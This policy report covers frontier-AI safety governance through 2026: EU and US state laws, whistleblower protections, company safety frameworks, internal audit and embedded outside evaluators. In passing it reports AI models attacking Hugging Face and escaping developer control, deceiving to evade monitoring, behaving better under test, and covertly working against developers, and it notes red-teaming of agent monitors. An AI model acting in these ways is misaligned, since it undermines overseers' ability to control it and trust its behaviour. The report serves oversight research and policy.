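The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, such as large cyberattacks or loss of human control. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Developers that do not sign it must prove compliance in other ways. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

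The safety chapter, in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), divides responsibility for systemic risk into four jobs and describes an arrangement that regulators will presume to be adequate:

- **Oversight** belongs to a board committee or another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** belongs to executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research.
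- **Support and monitoring**, including risk assessments, belongs to at least one executive who is not also responsible for research or product development.
- **Assurance**, meaning checks on whether the whole process works, belongs to someone such as a chief audit executive, who reports to the oversight body.

The third job affects OpenAI's reorganization of July 2026, which put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. An executive with both duties could own the risk but could not be the separate monitor. To benefit from the presumption, OpenAI would need to give the monitoring to another executive. It could instead argue that a different arrangement suits its structure, since the code allows alternatives.

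Signatories also promise that their management bodies will monitor whether people with these jobs have enough staff, money, information and computing power. OpenAI publicly promised computing power to its Superalignment team, but nobody independent could enforce the promise. The code still doesn't set an amount, because resources need only be "appropriate" to the risk.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests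 for information*.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have passed similar laws that impose their main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Only California's law is in force so far.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Outside audit |
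|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Outside assurance "as appropriate" |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | 15 days | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | Begins January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Begins January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | Every year from January 1, 2028 |

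All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including how the developer tests for catastrophic risks, when it uses outside assessors, and what internal governance ensures that staff carry out the framework. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It must also send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. A developer that breaks these rules or its own framework can be penalized up to $1 million per violation.

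The rule that developers must follow their frameworks lets safety staff tell a product manager who wants to skip a promised test that skipping it would be illegal, an argument they often lacked before. But the company writes the promises, so lawyers reviewing a framework have good reason to replace specific promises with vague ones. A developer that promises six weeks of testing risks a fine if it stops after four, but it would risk much less if it had promised only "appropriate testing".

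New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a final, amended version in March 2026. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the amended act takes its requirements for frameworks from California's law. The amended act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will receive reports and can write further rules. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

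Illinois followed in July 2026 and went furthest on audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that, from 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party every year to check whether they comply with the law, and must publish redacted reports. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* gives 2028 as the start date for the framework requirement too. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opposition, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

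California might not have required a report when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because its law counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception to get around its developer's monitoring can count without any injury if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The EU code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, still complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

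### Whistleblower protection

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. All employees are protected when they report violations, including a failure to follow the published framework. If a company punishes an employee for a protected report, the employee need only show that the report contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision without the report.

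Large developers must also let these safety employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The developer must send the employee a monthly update and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. Peiter Zatko alleged that Twitter's chief executive had controlled what the board heard about security. A channel like this makes such control harder, though managers may still write the responses that directors read.

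The protection has large gaps. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law doesn't protect contractors, who often do safety testing, and that it is unclear which employees count as safety staff. Warnings about catastrophic risk qualify only if the employee expects a single incident to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for one with $500 million in revenue, although the employee can also sue for damages.

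SB 53 protects safety employees who take these concerns to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate, but it does not list outside evaluators. The law would therefore have given little help to the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 if the dispute was only about what they told the evaluator METR.

The RAISE Act has no separate section on whistleblowers, but New York's general employment law already protects whistleblowers, including contractors, and covers reports of dangers to public health. Illinois protects whistleblowers and imposes stronger internal reporting duties than the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

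### Two studies of privacy officers

The AI laws are too new for anyone to know whether they change how companies behave. Researchers have studied privacy officers for much longer and disagree about how much influence these officers have.

In the early 1990s the management scholar H. Jeff Smith found that American executives mostly neglected privacy until an outside threat forced them to act. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers regarded as leaders in their field and found that they had real influence over company strategy. Their book *Privacy on the Ground* (2015) extended the research to Germany, France, Spain and Britain. They found the strongest privacy management in the United States and Germany, where regulation was more ambiguous. In France and Spain, where the rules were more specific, companies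 tended to concentrate on compliance procedures.

Suppose a company wants to sell data about where its users travel. If the law requires only a notice and a signed form, a junior lawyer can approve the plan in an afternoon. If the law forbids "unfair" practices and the regulator decides later what that means, executives need someone who can predict how the regulator and the public will react. That person can demand changes to the product because nobody else can confidently say it is safe to launch.

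For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), the law professor Ari Waldman interviewed people further down the hierarchy (engineers, other technologists and lawyers) and found that privacy barely affected how the technologists designed products. *Industry Unbound* (2021) draws on his interviews with scores of technology workers and on internal documents. In Waldman's account, many privacy staff sincerely believed in their work, but their companies turned it into forms, checklists and assessments that rarely threatened data collection. In this example of means–ends decoupling, companies could show regulators the paperwork as proof that they had obeyed the law.

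Both studies can be right about what they observed. Bamberger and Mulligan chose leading officers, who were likely to have more influence than most and to describe it favourably. Waldman asked the people privacy officers were supposed to influence. A privacy officer can brief the board every quarter and change a few important products while most engineers never meet anyone from the privacy office.

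The period also matters, because most of Bamberger and Mulligan's evidence dates from before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018 and requires companies to keep many more records. Their comparison of countries suggests that detailed procedural duties would push privacy offices towards the paperwork Waldman found.

The two accounts conflict over whether an officer's influence with senior executives usually changes products. Waldman's evidence is stronger on this point because engineers know what they were asked to build, though his participants may also have included unusually many critics. Neither study measured whether users' privacy improved.

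Germany's law was vague about how companies should protect privacy but firm about the privacy officer's position, which makes it an exception to the idea that officers' influence comes from vagueness. That combination looks promising for AI, because lawmakers can more easily specify who must be independent than which tests a future model should pass.

### What these laws settle

| Question | What law now settles | What it leaves to the company |
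|---|---|---|
| To whom does the team report? | Article 41 requires direct reporting to management; the EU code describes a separate executive for monitoring | In the three states, the whole reporting line |
| Can it stop a launch? | Companies must carry out certain reviews, and EU regulators can restrict a model | Whether anyone on the safety staff has a veto |
| Who controls its resources? | The EU code requires oversight by the management body | The amount, and most daily decisions |
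| Can it speak to the board or the public? | Facebook's assessor, platform compliance heads and California's internal channel can reach the top | Most statements to the public or to outside researchers |
| Is its mission still the same? | Illinois will require audits of compliance | Whether compliance reduces harm |

Lawmakers have done most to give safety staff access to company leaders, and least to give them authority over products. None of these rules lets a named safety officer make the final decision on a launch. The EU has instead given the Commission the power to restrict a dangerous model. A regulator is more independent than any employee, but it knows less about the model and will usually learn of a problem later.

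The laws may also make mission drift worse. A safety team with limited time will probably finish a report backed by a $1 million fine before it investigates a danger that no statute mentions. AI ethics workers who practised "minimum viable ethics" faced the same problem. An Illinois auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test in its framework and never ask whether those were the right tests.

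## Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the use of outside evaluators, 2023 to 2026

California requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but the developers can still rewrite those frameworks. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023 and has revised it several times. Google DeepMind published its own in 2024. Until autumn 2026, outsiders mostly had to judge both companies by these documents and by occasional tests of their models.

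### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

The first version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic put its existing models at level 2. A model that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe would belong at level 3 and need stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable before the required safeguards were ready.

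Later versions tightened some commitments and loosened others.

| Date | What became stronger | What became weaker |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A written case that safeguards are adequate, an internal channel for reporting breaches, outside comments on assessments | Tests for improvements made after training moved from every three months to every six |
| May 2025 | First use of level 3 safeguards | Level 3 security no longer had to stop the most sophisticated insiders |
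| February 2026 | Regular risk reports, a public plan for safety work, outside review of some reports | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whatever its rivals did |

Anthropic said it made the 2024 changes because a year's experience had shown that its rules were too rigid. It also admitted finishing one set of tests three days late. In 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, it changed its security rule to narrow what its level 3 safeguards had to achieve. Opus 4 was the first model to which Anthropic applied those safeguards. The company had not shown that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it could no longer rule this out.

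A developer needs a way to relax rules that turn out to be wrong, or it will avoid writing strict ones. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts this but argues that the bar should be much higher when a company changes a rule in response to a pending event. A company about to release a product has a strong incentive to accept its own arguments for an exception.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change of February 2026. It said that its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had done little to hold rivals to similar limits, and that no company could build the strongest safeguards, such as protection against theft by a foreign state, on its own. Jared Kaplan, a cofounder, told *TIME* that stopping while competitors raced ahead would help nobody. Under the new version, Anthropic would still delay a model if it believed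 both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Kaplan's argument is serious, because a pause by the most careful developer may leave the least careful one in the lead. But a promise to pause matters most when rivals are close, and Anthropic withdrew its promise for that case. The new condition also depends on Anthropic's judgement of who is leading, much as OpenAI's Charter let OpenAI judge which rivals were safety-conscious.

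Anthropic's later conduct was better than the weaker wording might suggest. By September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Anthropic did so after a series of incidents with its models, though no promise required it to.

### The scaling officer and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

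The policy gives responsibility to a named Responsible Scaling Officer. Kaplan, who was also Anthropic's chief science officer, took over the post from Sam McCandlish, another cofounder, in October 2024. Under the 2024 version of the policy, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and told the board before going ahead.

This arrangement gave the officer far more authority than most safety staff have, since a release needed his approval, but less independence, because he also helped lead the research that produced the models. Like Mia Glaese at OpenAI, he had too much responsibility for research to be the separate monitor that the EU's code of practice describes.

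Anthropic has an unusual check on its directors called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it announced in September 2023. The trust is a group of up to five people who own no shares in the company. A special class of stock lets them elect one director at first and a majority within about four years. Anthropic wanted these directors to be able to weigh the public interest against profit. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was one of the first trustees and left in 2024 to work for the US government. By May 2025 the trust had chosen two directors, the software executive Jay Kreps and Netflix cofounder Reed Hastings.

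The trustees cannot halt a launch. They can elect directors who could replace the chief executive, but that is a slow way to resolve a dispute about an imminent release. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic included this provision because the structure was experimental and might prove harmful, but it also allows the investors whom the trust is supposed to restrain to weaken it if enough of them agree. The trust has not yet faced a test like the one OpenAI's directors failed when they dismissed Sam Altman in 2023.

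### Departures from Anthropic

Anthropic hired some of the safety researchers who left OpenAI, including Jan Leike in May 2024, but it has also had departures. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards against misuse, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter warning that the world was in peril. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and at the company. He planned to study poetry, and he did not name a decision that he objected to.

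Jacob Coxon's resignation that September is weaker evidence about Anthropic's safety teams, because he worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. Evan Hubinger, a safety team leader who stayed, said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. He kept his job after saying this, which suggests that Anthropic's safety staff have some freedom to speak.

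In July 2024 McCandlish acknowledged that some severance agreements had barred former employees from criticizing Anthropic, and released them from the restriction. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic promised not to use such terms to prevent people from raising safety concerns.

### Google DeepMind's councils and framework

Google DeepMind uses committees where Anthropic has an officer. The company described two of them in 2025. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who led the company's work on responsibility, chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviewed research and products against Google's AI principles. Cofounder Shane Legg led the AGI Safety Council, which dealt with extreme risks from very powerful systems. Unlike the ethics board that DeepMind negotiated with Google in 2014, these committees had current products to examine. The people running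 them were senior enough to be heard, but they were all insiders.

DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, lists *critical capability levels*, the points at which a model could do severe harm without further safeguards. When tests suggest that a model is approaching one, staff prepare a response plan. The February 2025 version mentioned three councils that might approve such a plan, two at DeepMind and one at Google, but did not specify which would decide.

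The 2025 revisions strengthened the framework by adding deceptive behaviour and harmful manipulation to what it covered, and in September Google extended its reviews to some large internal uses of models that could speed up AI research. But Google warned in the February version that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic used much the same reasoning a year later.

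Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish the model's safety information until weeks later. The framework did not change in those weeks, so someone reading only that document would have missed the delay. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a promise it had made at an international summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments.

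### Grading twelve frameworks

The most detailed comparison of AI developers' safety frameworks is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI. It grades twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company finds, measures and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible.

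Anthropic received the highest total, 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The scores were low partly because the researchers judged a young industry by the standards of much older ones. They therefore also calculated that a company matching the best existing framework on every criterion would score 54%. That is three times the median, so most companies could improve a good deal by copying their competitors.

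The gap was widest in governance. Anthropic scored 75% for its executive risk officer, while no other company scored above 25%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including a pause in development, and did not make clear who had the final say or a veto. Some companies had weakened commitments between versions without clearly justifying the change.

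The study grades written commitments, not conduct, so a company that scored zero on internal audit may still have auditors. It mainly checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and the scoring involved judgement. The study predates Anthropic's revision of February 2026, so the version it ranked first still contained the promise to pause.

### How internal audit would work

An internal auditor checks whether a company's controls work and reports to the board, not to the managers who run those controls. Internal auditing dates from the 1930s and is now standard in listed companies. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI developer could adopt it. A chief audit executive would study the company's risks and propose a plan of what to examine, which the board would approve.

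Suppose a safety team tests a new model for its ability to help make biological weapons and concludes that the model is safe to release. An auditor would ask whether the team ran every test the framework required, whether the results support the conclusion, and whether an executive overruled anyone. The auditor would then report the findings to the board, even if the head of safety disagreed.

The auditor in this example must not have designed the tests. People who check their own work tend to repeat their assumptions and have a personal reason not to find a serious mistake. The usual professional rule therefore bars internal auditors from auditing any activity they were responsible for during the past year. The same rule prevents a safety team from serving as its company's internal audit, however honest its members are, because the board needs someone to check the team's work too.

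Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance. Model audits examine the danger most directly, but they go out of date quickly and can delay releases, which at the time came roughly every 110 days. Governance audits cost less and stay valid longer, because decision rights change slowly. They would suit the questions on which most frameworks scored badly, such as who can overrule a safety recommendation.

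A company can employ its auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Employees are easier to trust with secrets but depend on the company for their careers. An outside firm is freer to criticize, though it has to protect the same secrets and may want its contract renewed. Gomez and colleagues think that an internal chief working with outside specialists allows the most flexibility. The outside audits that Illinois will require are narrower, covering only compliance with the state's law.

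### Why evaluators moved inside the companies

From the launch of GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI let independent groups test early versions of its models before release. These first outside tests were narrower than an audit, because the groups usually measured what a model could do and saw little of how the company used it.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such tests come too late and cover too little. A model can cause harm while only employees are using it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. A model may also recognize a test and behave better than usual.

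OpenAI's loss of control over its models in 2026 illustrates the first two points. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that engineers noticed some of the unauthorized traffic in May but understood its importance only after an audit in July. Someone who received the finished model a week before its release could not have seen any of this.

METR had meanwhile been gaining more access to Anthropic's internal work. For a review in October 2025, it saw internal documents, received written answers and interviewed key employees. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. Two months later METR (2026), doing roughly the job of an internal auditor from outside the company, judged that one section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.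 The section relied partly on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, and METR criticized the survey's sample size and questions.

Early in 2026, Google DeepMind took part in a pilot with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and some confidential information. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company then approved which of that information could be made public.

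In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give permanent, employee-like access to *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside the company. They would check whether the developer kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this at once, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details still needed work.

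### METR inside Anthropic

On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work at the company. The team's six members have company computers and desks, and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish.

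The first major report came three weeks later and examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and to list the important evidence it could not discuss.

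The redactions in this case covered a great deal, although Anthropic had described those it could require as narrow. They are narrow in purpose, since the company may not cut a conclusion because it is embarrassing. But the subject made extensive redactions likely, because a competitor would want the details of how a company speeds up its research.

METR had published another review in October under older terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had nevertheless redacted nothing. The reviewers had worked only from the company's internal version of its report, so there was less to redact. An evaluator with deeper access learns more but can show readers a smaller share of it. The public then has to rely more on the evaluator's judgement,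 so the evaluator's independence matters more.

Most of the evidence was missing, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) recounted that the November report still raised concern about how close companies were to AI that builds its successors, and that people in the field called for new laws.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own program on November 16. It chose four organizations and gave each a separate task.

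| Assessor | Task | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI approves in advance which employees it can talk to freely |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first assessment covers only that run |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
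| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models to monitor and correct training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The pilot's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), include an unusual limit on publishing what employees say in conversation. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, such as from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

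The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also gives the company control over the kind of evidence that outsiders would find hardest to get elsewhere. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". She complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that assessors could ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this work existed yet, and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

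Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which OpenAI approves the staff who take part. Transluce acknowledges that the arrangement is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz welcomed the four assessors but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise.

### Access, money and publication compared

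METR's access at Anthropic is broader than any assessor's at OpenAI. It is meant to be permanent, while two of OpenAI's four assessors have pilots, one of six weeks and one of four months. OpenAI has spread the work over more organizations, so it depends less on one evaluator's judgement. But none of the four has a task as broad as checking whether the company keeps its promises, one of the jobs Amodei had in mind.

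Of the three organizations, METR is the most financially independent of AI companies. It relies on donations, refuses them from employees of leading AI companies, and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It has taken no funding from AI companies, although it discloses that they give it significant free use of their models. Transluce is accepting no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI is covering the computing costs. Goodfire's relationship looks more commercial. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

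The rights to publish are similar in principle. Both companies can remove confidential information, and evaluators can tell readers when this matters. OpenAI can also ask for a delay. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company had included time to fix problems before publication in its principles for outside assessors. Security researchers accept such delays for software flaws because early publication could help attackers. A delay is harder to justify for a finding about how executives made a decision.

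The published terms do not let an evaluator at either company stop a training run or a launch. Transluce comes closest to having someone who can act on its findings, because it will send an unredacted report to OpenAI's board safety committee and can take disputes to the committee.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei cited the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks as a precedent, and Anthropic later made the same comparison. It fits the daily work well, because a bank examiner has a desk in the building, reads internal records and learns things that someone visiting once a year would miss.

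Bank examiners are legally entitled to see a bank's records, and their agency can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice. The bank does not invite them and cannot send them away, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to have it there. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written before the terms were public, Gyges (2026) argued that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also doubted METR's independence, citing its own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and share a research centre with some of them.

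METR helped to invent the kind of policy that Anthropic adopted in 2023, and says it prototyped the idea of tying safeguards to measured abilities. If METR now assesses whether such a policy works, it is partly judging its own idea, which an internal auditor would have to avoid. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report in May shows that it can be severe with a company it knows well, but not that it would be as severe with the approach itself.

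Rosenbacke and colleagues make the objection more general. They argue that an outside supervisor can work in the organization's building and still be independent, but only if the organization doesn't pay it and it doesn't answer to managers. They also want the supervisor to have the power to stop a dangerous activity. At most laboratories, they write, an outsider can "ask, warn or publish" but can't stop anything. METR largely meets the condition about payment, but no embedded evaluator has the power to stop a dangerous activity.

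Bank supervision suggests that the source of an evaluator's money matters less than whether the company being evaluated can cut it off. The main US supervisor of national banks gets most of its budget from fees that the banks pay, but it can still be strict because the law requires them to pay even after an unwelcome report. The same applies to access, where METR's position is weak because Anthropic could end the arrangement, although doing so publicly after a critical report would be embarrassing.

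### Reasons for starting with less

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries that the terms "verifying" and "auditing" suggest more than the science can yet support. Accountants can check a company's books against settled rules, but no such rules exist for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, and a model may simply have learned to do well on the tests. An evaluator with the power to stop training would have to use it based on evidence that other experts could reasonably interpret differently. Cotra argues that publishing that evidence is how the field can develop standards.

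*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the British research institute GovAI, also recommends beginning now. The first assessments would cover how a company monitors its internal AI agents, what it allows them to do, and whether its models are aligned. But GovAI asks for continuous work, detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate disputes, which is much more than a six-week pilot provides.

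Rosenbacke and colleagues agree about starting small, despite their objection. They studied fifty older forms of control, from referees to second signatures, and found that almost all began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. Banking supervision began as an agreement among banks and later became law. They propose a similar order for AI. Companies would first publish who has the power to stop which activities, then sign contracts that give an outsider that power, and finally come under a law that makes those contracts permanent.

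This history may be too encouraging because it covers arrangements that survived, and an agreement that lapsed after a few years would be less likely to be included. A company can also use a modest program to argue that no law is needed. Transluce's pilot would make that harder, because Transluce will publish which kinds of access it asked for, which OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Lawmakers could use that list to decide which kinds of access companies should be required to give. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not agreed on the details.
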